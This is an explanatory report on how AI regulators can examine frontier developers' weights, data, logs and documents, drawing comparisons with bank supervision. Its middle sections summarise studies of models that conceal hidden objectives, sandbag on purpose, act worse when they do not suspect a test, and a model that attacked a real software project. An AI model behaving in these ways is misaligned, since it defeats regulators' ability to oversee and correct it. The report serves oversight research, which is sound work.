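# On-Site Examination or Transfer of Model Weights and Data: How AI Regulators Can Inspect Frontier Developers

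## What is examined, and where it can be examined

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic make claims about their models, for example that a model will refuse to help with a cyberattack or that outsiders cannot steal it. A public agency that has to check such a claim needs evidence, and most of that evidence is inside the company. The agency can examine it there, by sending people to the developer's offices or connecting to the developer's systems remotely, or have it transferred to a guarded workspace or the agency's own machines.

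Bank supervisors and drug inspectors have long faced a similar choice, but with AI the most important thing to inspect is a computer file. Inspectors have to visit a drug factory, whereas anyone with the right access can copy a model in hours, and a stolen copy works as well as the original. An agency also learns little by looking only at the public product. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information seldom reveals the exact conditions of a developer's tests, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

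### The artifacts

An examiner inspects a developer for a regulator, and an artifact is anything the examiner may need to look at. The six kinds of artifact that matter most differ considerably in size, secrecy and how easily someone can change them.

The weights are the numbers a model learned in training. Together with the code that runs them, they make up the model. Developers of closed models (those whose weights the company keeps to itself) rarely publish the number of weights, but a trillion weights at two bytes each would take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive and crosses a one-gigabit connection in under five hours. Running the model is harder because all the weights have to be held in the memory of specialised chips. No artifact is more secret than the weights. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill now before Congress, lists unauthorized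 access to them as a critical safety incident, alongside losing control of the model. A saved file stays the same until somebody replaces it, but developers adjust their models often, and an examiner cannot tell by eye whether the file has been replaced since the day before. The product's behavior also depends on the filters and standing instructions around the weights, which the developer can change in minutes.

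A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the developer saves partway through training. It is as large as the finished weights, or several times larger if it includes what the training software needs to resume. A long run can leave many checkpoints, each about as sensitive as the final model. Deletion is a bigger worry here than tampering, because an engineer who deletes old checkpoints to free storage may destroy the only evidence of when in training a capability appeared.

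Training data is the text, code, images and other material from which the model learned. Ten trillion tokens (word fragments of roughly four characters) take up about forty terabytes as plain text, and video takes up far more. Companies keep training data secret for commercial reasons and sometimes for legal ones, because it can contain personal information and other people's copyrighted work. Engineers also filter and remix the data between training runs, so an examiner has to ask for the data used in a specific run and then find a way to confirm that the company provided the right data.

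The source code that trains a model, serves it to users and filters its answers is small by comparison and might fit on a memory stick. Companies guard it closely because competitors could learn their training methods from it. Engineers change the code many times a day, but version-control software records and dates each change, so code is one of the easier artifacts to match to a particular date.

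Logs of internal use record what employees, and AI agents working for them, did with a model inside the company, often before release. They grow every day and mix trade secrets with personal data about staff. They are also the easiest of the six to lose, because an administrator can shorten the retention period or switch logging off. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) notes that critics have called internal use a blind spot in many earlier proposals for governing AI.

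Internal documents, such as test reports, risk assessments and the minutes of the meeting that approved a release, take up almost no storage but take a long time to read. Some are confidential between the company and its lawyers. People also revise them, and a memo written with an examiner in mind is weaker evidence than one written to get the work done.

An agency will usually need to examine more than one artifact. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one component in isolation and assumes the result applies to the whole. They want auditors to review governance records and interview staff as well as study the model's internals. They also warn that a change to the model, to the software around it or to how people use it can make a sound conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

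### Four arrangements

In an on-site examination, examiners work at the developer's premises. They read documents on company machines, interview engineers, watch tests run, and can request more files when an answer sounds odd. The artifacts stay in place and under the developer's control, since its staff administer the computers the examiners use.

In a remote examination, examiners work away from the developer's premises, using documents, video or a connection to systems the developer runs. The usual connection is an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another and get answers back. An ordinary API gives black-box access, meaning the examiner sees the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access also includes the weights or the model's internal computations. With either kind of access, testing is called developer-hosted if the model stays on machines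 the developer controls. Examiners can do this testing from the developer's building or from their own.

There are also two options between on-site examination and transfer. A secure data room is a physical or virtual workspace where approved people analyse sensitive material and only checked results leave. A sealed computing environment uses hardware to provide much of the protection that guards and rules provide in a data room. It runs an agreed program on hidden inputs and can prove which program ran through an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the exact software running on it. In principle, the examiner can test the model without seeing the weights or showing the developer the test questions.

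In a custody transfer, the developer gives the agency a copy of an artifact, which the agency stores and runs itself. The agency can then run tests without asking permission for each one, but it needs chips, engineers who can get an unfamiliar model working, and security good enough to protect the file from thieves and foreign intelligence services.

Agencies can combine these arrangements, and it makes more sense to choose an arrangement for each artifact than for each developer. An agency might read risk assessments in its own office, visit the company to conduct interviews and inspect logs, and send test questions to a model that stays on the company's machines.

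### Independence and tamper-resistance

Independence is the examiner's freedom to choose questions, samples, methods and conclusions without the examined firm's consent. A firm that controls the questions can limit the examination to cyberattacks and avoid questions about deception. Choosing the samples means deciding which version of the model to test, which week of logs to read and which employees to interview. Whoever runs the tests decides how many attempts the model gets, which tools it has and whether the safety filters are on. Independence also includes deciding what goes into the report and who may read it.

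An examiner can control one of these decisions but not the others. Brundage and colleagues write that access to non-public information usually depends on one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They also write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments.

Tamper-resistance is the difficulty of substituting, altering or withholding evidence without the examiner noticing. It also has four parts:

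- The artifact is genuine, so that the model under test is the model the claim is about. A hash helps with this. It is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes, so matching hashes mean, for practical purposes, identical files. They do not show that customers get their answers from that file.
- The set is complete. This is probably the hardest property to establish, because an examiner has no fingerprint for a log that she never heard of.
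- The test ran as specified, with the agreed prompts and settings, and nobody quietly routed the examiner's requests to a better-behaved model.
- The results are the same in the report as they were on the machine.

Moving the artifact helps with only some of these. An agency that runs the weights on its own computers can verify that the test ran as specified and that the company did not edit the results. But whether it received the right weights, or all of the logs, depends on what happened before the handover.

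Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, and auditors can rule out materially significant deception by the company only at the highest. In January 2026 they placed the best current practice at the first level and judged the top two not yet technically or organizationally feasible.

### What law and agreements allow

The European Union has gone furthest in giving a regulator compulsory access. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

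Under the first power, set out in the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may request the documentation that the Act obliges a provider to keep, plus any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider that leaves something out therefore takes a legal risk even if the examiner has no technical means of spotting the gap.

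The second power, under the European Commission's *Article 92*, lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself when the information from Article 91 is not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risks across the Union. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording does not mention weights, but the detailed rules of 20 July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), list them among the possible forms of access, along with hosting infrastructure and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during a session. Access can equal or exceed that of the provider's own employees.

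The same rules let the Commission make a provider disable any logging that would record what the Commission does with the model. This keeps the provider from reading the test questions and preparing for them, but the Commission must then keep its own record if it later wants to prove which tests it ran. Before appointing an expert to do the testing, the Commission must also consider any ownership, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months.

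Neither Article 92 nor the July access rules mention entering a provider's premises or settle whether access to weights includes taking a copy. Each access decision must specify the technical means and conditions. So it seems the Commission could seek any of the four arrangements, and a provider could object by citing the requirement that access be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives.

In the United States, the federal government relies on developers' consent. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), told officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers would give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of cyber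 capabilities. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes this design because the same director sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside party to catch errors.

Officials finalized the framework in August, but CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released it. Public knowledge of it comes from press reports and unnamed sources. According to Nolan, the framework covers closed models that are nearly ready to launch, in high-security environments with detailed logging of access. She does not report whose environments these are, so the arrangement could be a transfer of custody or something closer to a secure data room.

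Illinois has turned to private auditors instead. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the new state law with those of California and New York, which generally require developers to assess and disclose their own risks. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which predates the signing, gives 1 January 2028 as the start of annual audits by an independent third party. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the auditor must get all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. But the developer still hires the auditor, and "reasonably necessary" leaves room for dispute over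 whether a compliance audit requires access to the weights.

The FRONTIER Act would bring a similar audit into federal law. Members of both parties introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action beyond referral to committee as of September. The annual audit would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also face assessments by verification organizations that the Commerce Department licenses. The regulator would receive unredacted copies, and PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026) adds that the assessment reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

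Britain's experience in 2026 shows most clearly what voluntary access can achieve. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gets them through voluntary agreements with the major laboratories (The Indian Express, *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, 2026). This access can be extensive. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in July AISI tested Mythos 5 without the safeguards Anthropic uses on its general-release models, and that the model tried to attack a real software project. AISI could publish this finding even though it was unfavorable to Anthropic.

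Anthropic released the next model, Mythos 5.1, to approved partners on 1 September. Citing the Financial Times, IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that the company had declined to submit the model to AISI while giving similar American organizations access. AISI had never missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Nobody has confirmed the reason. The US government had briefly restricted exports of Mythos 5 in June, so a foreign agency's access can depend on Washington as well as on the developer. No published account links that restriction to the refusal.

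A government spokesperson replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before. By 25 September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, was relaying reports that AISI would not get new models from either company. But Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) mentions that on 9 September Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an outside institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic also published a joint review of the July incident, so they were still working together. Anthropic, however, chose who would examine which model. AISI had no power to demand Mythos 5.1, whereas a provider that refuses a formal request under Article 92 risks a fine.

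## How much access each question needs

A regulator that can demand access must still decide how much to request. The developer can object that a request for everything goes beyond the purpose of the examination, but too little access may leave the regulator with tests that no model could fail. Planning therefore starts with writing down the claim under examination and looking for the least access that could prove it false.

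If a developer claims that its chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks, an examiner can start with the public product, because one helpful answer to an attacker's question refutes the claim. If the developer claims that the model could not give useful help even without its refusals, the examiner needs a version that does not refuse, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. If the developer claims that it filtered nerve-agent chemistry out of the training data, the examiner needs the data, because a model may not reproduce material that was in it.

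Failing to refute a claim is weaker than confirming it. If 3,000 prompts drawn at random from a pool all produce refusals, the failure rate for that pool is below about 0.1 percent, with 95 percent confidence (as a rule of thumb, three divided by the number of trials). But attackers don't choose prompts at random. They keep rewording a request until something works, so the written claim should also specify which attacker it covers and how long that attacker can keep trying. An examiner can't plan a test of "the model is safe" until someone defines what would count as unsafe.

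### From prompts to training data

Brundage and colleagues set the minimum at black-box sampling through an API, with request limits high enough for serious testing. At this level, the examiner can also ask for two things the public doesn't get, neither of which requires access to the model's internals. One is a version of the model with few or no safeguards, which Brundage and colleagues consider necessary for estimating the worst a system could do. The other is the raw chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

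The next level of access is to output probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Software converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. If a model has a 55 percent chance of beginning a refusal and a 45 percent chance of beginning a helpful answer, the probabilities show the examiner a risk that a single refusal would not reveal. The examiner could learn nearly the same thing by asking the question a few hundred times, so extra queries can sometimes replace deeper access.

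Activations are the numbers that each layer of the model computes while it processes text. Examiners can train a probe, a small program that uses these numbers to predict, for example, whether a reply is a lie. They can also steer the model by adding numbers to its activations to strengthen or weaken a tendency.

Fine-tuning means training the model further on new examples, which changes its weights. It can bring out an ability that prompts alone did not. A developer can offer fine-tuning as a service, where the examiner sends the examples and can then query the altered model remotely.

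Access to the weights can mean either that an agency may run its own programs on them or that it holds a copy. Reading activations, steering and fine-tuning are all computations on the weights, so the agency can do them as well on the developer's machines as on its own. Holding a copy mainly gives the agency more control.

An agency with a full copy of a model could still be unable to say what went into it, because nobody can simply read the training text off the weights. An examiner may also learn from the training data what to look for in the model.

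### What each resource buys

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied three auditing resources together, whereas earlier studies had usually varied one at a time. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a probe to stand in for the auditor. They changed how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries it could use, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it contained. The number of parameters was their measure of the auditor's computing power. The lowest level of access was the output alone. Higher levels added the raw score or the output probabilities, then the hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. They ran every combination 64 times and scored the probes on cases held back from training.

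| Task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect manipulated responses | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | 100 to 3,000 per model | about 1,200 to 30,000 |

The fairness gap is the absolute difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, or |E[f(x) | group 1] − E[f(x) | group 0]|. Deeper access reduced the average error of the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor who can see them has the relevant information and mostly needs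 more of it.

In the manipulation task, the auditor sends one input and a dishonest developer returns the model's response to a different one. Goyal and colleagues chose substitute inputs that flipped the model's prediction but left its confidence about the same. They measured the probe's success by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

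Probes that saw only the prediction stayed at about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. Adding the raw score raised this by 0.08 on average, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the first hidden layer, closest to the input, added another 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model. These averages include the smallest probes and the shortest lists of queries, so an auditor with larger probes and more queries would do better than the combined result of roughly 0.69.

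The depth of access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. When Goyal and colleagues swapped in the nearest input with the opposite prediction, the raw score alone was enough to detect the swap almost perfectly, because the model is close to undecided on such inputs. A more determined developer might also fake the activations. Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than flipping an answer, but they did not test it.

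The lie-detection experiment used an existing collection of replies from four openly available language models. In each transcript, a user asks whether a statement is true, and the model has hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe receives the question and the reply but not the instructions. Giving it access to one hidden layer, the one nearest the output, raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer added at most 0.01. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probe reached 0.90, slightly less than the 0.92 it reached with 100 transcripts and one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it reached 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

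The averages combine very different results for individual models. Using only the reply text, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for the Mistral model, which was also the only one for which extra transcripts could make up for missing layers. A rule based on tests of one developer's model could easily require too much or too little access to another's.

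The most worrying result for an examiner is that probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies. With full access and all the data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie in their training set and 0.67 on other kinds. On one unfamiliar kind, in which a model picks a wrong multiple-choice answer because the user has announced a harmful purpose, they scored 0.49 on Meta's Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than chance. Using hidden layers gave slightly worse results there than using output probabilities alone. For probes that used hidden layers, adding training transcripts also lowered the average score on unfamiliar lies. The probes had probably learned to detect instructed deception specifically, and may have relied partly on traces of the instruction itself.

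The direction of these results is believable for a frontier model because it follows from the tasks, since a question about outputs can be answered from outputs, and a bare yes or no cannot reveal which input produced it. The exact number of queries that more access saves is unlikely to carry over. In two of the three tasks, the audited models take five numbers as input and have fewer than a thousand weights, so a model with a trillion weights is about a billion times larger. The lie detection task used realistic models but artificial lies. Goyal and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, training data or possession of weights, and their auditor could not adapt its queries to earlier results. Their finding that computing power matters little for detecting manipulation and lies covers only the size of the probe, not the far greater computing power needed to run the model itself.

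### Looking for something nobody has described

In those three tasks the auditor knows what to look for, but an examiner checking whether a model has learned some unwanted goal does not. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this situation with an auditing game. They trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking (earning high scores in training in ways the designers did not intend) and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was.

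*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in an auditing game found the model's hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, the successful teams had access to the weights and training data, while the team that failed had only API access. This is good evidence that deeper access can matter, but it rests on one team's failure. The result also doesn't establish whether the weights or the training data made the difference, since the successful teams had both. That distinction matters a great deal to a regulator, because searching a dataset does not require a copy of the model.

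Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger version, with an AI agent as the investigator. They made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B and gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as constant flattery or a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained the models not to admit to these behaviors. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

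The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat. The best result, 58.0 percent, came from a tool that needed no access to the model's internals. A second AI model wrote varied opening passages, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered activations did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the models most thoroughly trained in concealment.

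Part of the problem was that the agent made poor use of good evidence. One tool, which breaks activations down into recognisable topics, pointed to competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering toward honesty made some models confess to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. The agent was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a human specialist might get more out of the same tools. Still, an agency that gains access to activations without hiring people who can interpret them may learn very little. Even the best black-box tool needs more than a chat window, because the developer must let the examiner control the input format.

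Fine-tuning addresses a different question, whether a model is performing below its ability (sandbagging), which could make a dangerous model look harmless. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at AISI with five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. The investigators first spent 160 person-hours working with prompts, transcripts and activations. They identified one of the two sandbaggers, missed the other and wrongly labelled the remaining three models as sandbaggers. After another 80 person-hours with fine-tuning allowed, they classified two of the five models correctly, still fewer than guessing would give on average.

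Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every model that had been deliberately underperforming. It did not reliably identify those models, because some of the others improved too. An examiner who only wants to know how capable a model is can still use the score after training. Taylor and colleagues warn that underperformance planted by researchers may be easier to remove than underperformance that arises on its own. The demonstration also has to come from the task being tested, since training on other tasks did not work.

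### Models that recognise tests

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that examiners can no longer assume this. Apollo, which tests frontier models for deception, wrote it with AVERI, the auditing organisation where Brundage works. Several recent models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT 5.5, have written in their reasoning that they might be in a test. A model that can deceive and recognise a test could behave well for the examiner and differently afterwards.

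The best evidence comes from an experiment by Apollo and OpenAI on the model o3. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent when the researchers removed passages about being tested from the model's reasoning, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent when they inserted such passages. An ordinary test could therefore have shown little more than half the rate that appeared without those passages.

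Reading a model's reasoning does not catch every case in which it recognizes a test. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's analysis of its Mythos Preview model, which found written signs of test recognition at a rate of 0.8 percent and unwritten signs, detected in the activations, at 6.5 percent. Apollo concludes that outside evaluators need access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with reduced safeguards, and activations. It also wants evaluators to have any controls the developer has for dampening a model's recognition of tests.

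Apollo would benefit from wider access, and the Mythos Preview figures come from the developer's own tools, with no independent way to count the true cases. The o3 result is harder to dismiss, but it requires only permission to edit the model's written reasoning, not access to activations. Ordinary API access does not allow such edits, so part of Apollo's case is an argument for better access to text.

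The finding of diminishing returns narrows the rest of the case but does not refute it. If most of the benefit comes with the first hidden layer, an examiner has good reason to ask for some activations but less reason to insist on all of them. The poor results on unfamiliar lies are a bigger problem for Apollo, because a probe for test recognition also has to learn from made-up examples and might miss the form that recognition takes in a real examination. An examiner should test such a probe on kinds of cases that were not in its training before relying on it. Goyal and colleagues measured only the benefit of reading activations, though. Apollo's argument for internal access is strongest for steering, which lets the examiner change what the model appears to recognise and see whether its behavior changes.

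None of this requires the agency to own a copy of the model. Apollo itself suggests sensitive tests could take place in protected, isolated environments. The table below gives the least access likely to answer some typical questions. "Computations only" means the weights can stay with the developer, as long as the examiner can confirm which model ran.

| Examination question | Least access likely to answer it | Copy of the weights, or only computations on them? |
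|---|---|---|
| Does the public product refuse to help with cyberattacks? | Prompts and answers, with safeguards on | Computations only |
| What could the model do if its safeguards failed? | Prompts, answers and raw reasoning from a version without safeguards, plus fine-tuning | Computations only |
| Does the model treat two groups of people differently? | Prompts and answers in large numbers | Computations only |
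| Did the reported answers come from the inputs the examiner sent? | Output probabilities and activations, including the layer nearest the input | Computations only |
| Does the model behave worse when it does not suspect a test? | Raw reasoning that the examiner can edit, some activations, and steering | Computations only |
| Does the model have a hidden objective? | Prompts in any format, activations, and a search of the training data | Computations only, plus access to the data |
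| Did the training data contain material that the developer says it removed? | Training data, filtering code and records of the training run | Neither |
| Did managers release the model despite a bad test result? | Internal documents, logs and interviews | Neither |
| Can the agency repeat its tests after the developer withdraws the model or stops cooperating? | The weights and the code that runs them | A copy, with the agency or a third party |

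## Bank examinations on site and off site

An AI regulator can answer some questions only by reading a developer's internal files and talking to the people who wrote them. Bank supervisors have done this for generations, but they also do much of their work off site, monitoring most banks through the accounts the banks file. They send examiners to find out whether those accounts are true and what they leave out.

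### From quarterly accounts to follow-up

An examination starts with an off-site review. Every commercial bank in the United States files a call report each quarter, which gives its loans, overdue debts, income and capital under common definitions. Supervisors feed these figures into statistical models that estimate which banks are in trouble. *Forecasting High-Risk Composite CAMELS Ratings* (Gaul, Jones and Uysal, 2019) tested newer machine-learning methods on three decades of data and found that the standard model was already adequate.

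Off-site analysis helps supervisors decide the scope of an on-site examination, which can be full-scope, covering the whole bank, or targeted at one area, such as property lending. *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life* (Cole and Gunther, 1995) explains that supervisors use off-site analysis to bring forward the examination of a weakening bank, pick the areas that need most attention, and send their most experienced examiners to the worst cases.

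The lead examiner then sends the bank a request list, which typically asks for the loan register, lending policies, board minutes, internal audit reports and a list of overdue loans. The examiners draw their sample from the register, so they can't sample a loan that is missing from it. But they can check whether the loans in the register add up to the total in the bank's ledger, and whether the ledger matches the call report.

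Most American banks know when examiners will arrive, because supervisors schedule examinations at least several months ahead, partly to give banks time to prepare (Hirtle and Lopez, 1999, *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations*). In Italy, small mutual banks do not know in advance whether the Bank of Italy has selected them for inspection or when its inspectors will come (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2019, *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision*). Advance notice helps a bank have its files ready sooner, but also gives it time to make them look better.

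Examiners start with the loan files when they arrive. They often choose the largest and weakest loans, which covers a lot of money with few files, and add a random sample if they want to estimate the error rate in the rest. Passalacqua and colleagues list material that Italian inspectors can read but off-site reports don't contain: the borrower's application, approval papers, collateral records, and emails between the bank and the borrower.

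Suppose a bank has lent €1 million against a building it values at €1.2 million. An examiner reads the loan file and finds that the valuation is four years old and that the borrower has been paying interest out of a second loan from the same bank. The examiner thinks the building would sell for €700,000 and that the borrower has no other way to repay. The bank should therefore recognize a loss of about €300,000, although its quarterly accounts listed the loan as sound.

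Examiners also test transactions. They might follow one loan from the application through approval and payment to the figure in the call report, checking at each step that the right person signed and that the amounts agree. They interview loan officers, risk managers and directors to help judge whether people follow the written procedures. If a loan officer can't explain why she approved an exception, the examiners have a reason to pull more files.

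At the closing meeting, the examiners present their findings, and managers can correct errors of fact. The supervisor then issues a confidential report and, in the United States, a rating. Hirtle and Lopez note that only the bank's senior managers and the relevant supervisory staff know the rating, and that supervisors never publish it. This secrecy makes it easier for a bank to be candid, but it depends on the agency's security, and thieves have taken bank data from regulators.

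Follow-up can last longer than the visit. The supervisor sets deadlines for the bank to fix problems, asks for proof that it has done so, and may send examiners back to check.

### CAMELS, resident teams and the ECB

The American rating takes its name, CAMELS, from the six things examiners assess: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Regulators added the last in 1997, so older studies refer to CAMEL ratings. Examiners score each component from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) and give the bank an overall score on the same scale. They use judgment to set the overall score rather than averaging the components, so a bank with plenty of capital can still get a poor rating if its managers don't understand its risks.

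Federal law has required annual on-site examinations of most banks since 1991. Smaller banks with ample capital and good ratings can go 18 months between examinations, and Cole and Gunther wrote in 1995 that banks rated 4 or 5 generally had two a year. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has long kept resident examiners at the largest ones year-round. They carry out a series of targeted examinations and get to know the bank well, but they may come to see things as its managers do.

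The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area and separates the two jobs. One group of supervisors follows each bank from day to day, and an operationally independent team carries out inspections. Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis (2026), in *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks’ commercial real estate risk*, describe four phases:

- Preparation, with a formal notification, an information request and a kick-off meeting.
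- Fieldwork, when inspectors review files and interview staff.
- Reporting, which ends with a final report and a closing meeting.
- Follow-up, which starts with a letter to the chief executive listing required or recommended actions and, where applicable, deadlines.

The on-site missions studied typically lasted up to three months. The ECB's 2018 guide to inspections asks the bank to give inspectors lockable offices and read-only access to its computer systems. Inspectors can leave notes and draft findings in a locked office overnight without the bank's staff reading them. Read-only access lets inspectors look up a loan themselves, so an employee doesn't learn which loan interests them or choose what to print. It also prevents them from changing a record by accident, or being accused of it.

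### What examiners learn that the accounts don't show

A supervisor could rely on a bank's accounts if they were accurate and complete. Cole and Gunther compared how well an off-site model and examiners' ratings predicted bank failures. They built the model from seven figures in the call report, including capital, income and overdue loans, and fitted it to failures between 1986 and early 1988. They then applied it to accounts from the end of 1987 and checked which banks failed between April 1988 and March 1990. Of the 9,880 banks for which they had ratings, 244 failed.

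For each method, they ranked the banks from worst to best and calculated the share of failures that fell in the worst tenth. A random ranking would put about 10 percent of the failures there.

| Date of the accounts behind the rating | Banks | Failures in the worst tenth by examination rating | Failures in the worst tenth by off-site model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1987 | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
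| Third or fourth quarter of 1987 | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Second to fourth quarter of 1987 | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Any time in 1987 | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| Any date | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
| 1986 or earlier only | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

Recent ratings predicted failure about as well as the model did, and older ones did much worse. Part of that gap may come from which banks had old ratings. In the 1980s, supervisors cut back full-scope examinations most at small banks and banks they thought sound, so banks that failed with old ratings had often deteriorated since their last examination. The comparison is also a little unfair to examiners, because a rating is meant to describe a bank's overall condition, not to predict failure.

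A supervisor would still need examinations, because the off-site model used figures that examiners had helped to correct. Cole and Gunther point out that examiners make banks write off bad loans, and the corrected figures then go into the call report. Without the visits, the model's forecasts would probably have deteriorated, though nobody could measure by how much from these data.

Hirtle and Lopez studied how long a supervisor can still learn something from an old examination that isn't in the bank's latest accounts. They used full-scope examinations from 1989 to 1995, between roughly 4,000 and 9,000 a year, and compared two models that predicted a bank's next rating. Both models used the bank's accounts and a few background facts, such as its region, and the second also used its previous rating. They fitted both models to one year's examinations and tested them on the next year's.

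Each model gave a probability for each of the five possible ratings. Hirtle and Lopez scored the forecasts by −(1/N) Σ log pₙ, where N is the number of banks and pₙ is the probability the model assigned to the rating that bank n received. Lower scores are better. A probability of 0.8 for the correct rating adds 0.22 to the sum, and a probability of 0.2 adds 1.61.

The previous rating improved the forecasts until it was between six and twelve quarters old, but for banks already rated 3, 4 or 5, it stopped helping after three to six quarters. It also lost value faster early in the period, when the whole industry was under stress. In the forecasts for 1990, the model using only the accounts gave the right rating for about 67 percent of banks examined in the previous six quarters, and adding the old rating raised this to roughly 75 percent. For banks with older examinations, both models were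 right only about 40 percent of the time.

These findings are consistent with the two-quarter limit in Cole and Gunther's study, because a rating can be too old to predict failure better than recent accounts and still add information to them. Wheelock and Wilson (2005), in *The Contribution of On‐Site Examination Ratings to an Empirical Model*, likewise found that examiners' ratings helped explain which banks failed. But all of this research measures the information in a rating, which combines files, interviews and the examiner's judgment. It doesn't show whether examiners had to be on site to get that information.

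### Whether inspections change banks

The effect of an inspection on a bank's behavior is hard to measure because supervisors tend to inspect weak banks. If an inspected bank later reports more bad loans, the inspection may have exposed them, or the supervisor may have picked a bank whose loans were already going bad. Researchers usually compare the change at inspected banks with the change at similar uninspected ones over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. It works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount, on average, without the inspections.

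The Italian study comes closest to a randomized experiment. Each year between 2010 and 2017, the Bank of Italy screened the country's mutual banks and marked about 143 as eligible for inspection. A computer program ranked the eligible banks, and the number of inspectors available in each region limited how many the Bank could inspect, which was 77 on average. Passalacqua and colleagues argue that a bank's rank among the eligible banks had little to do with its quality, so the choice of which to inspect was as good as random.

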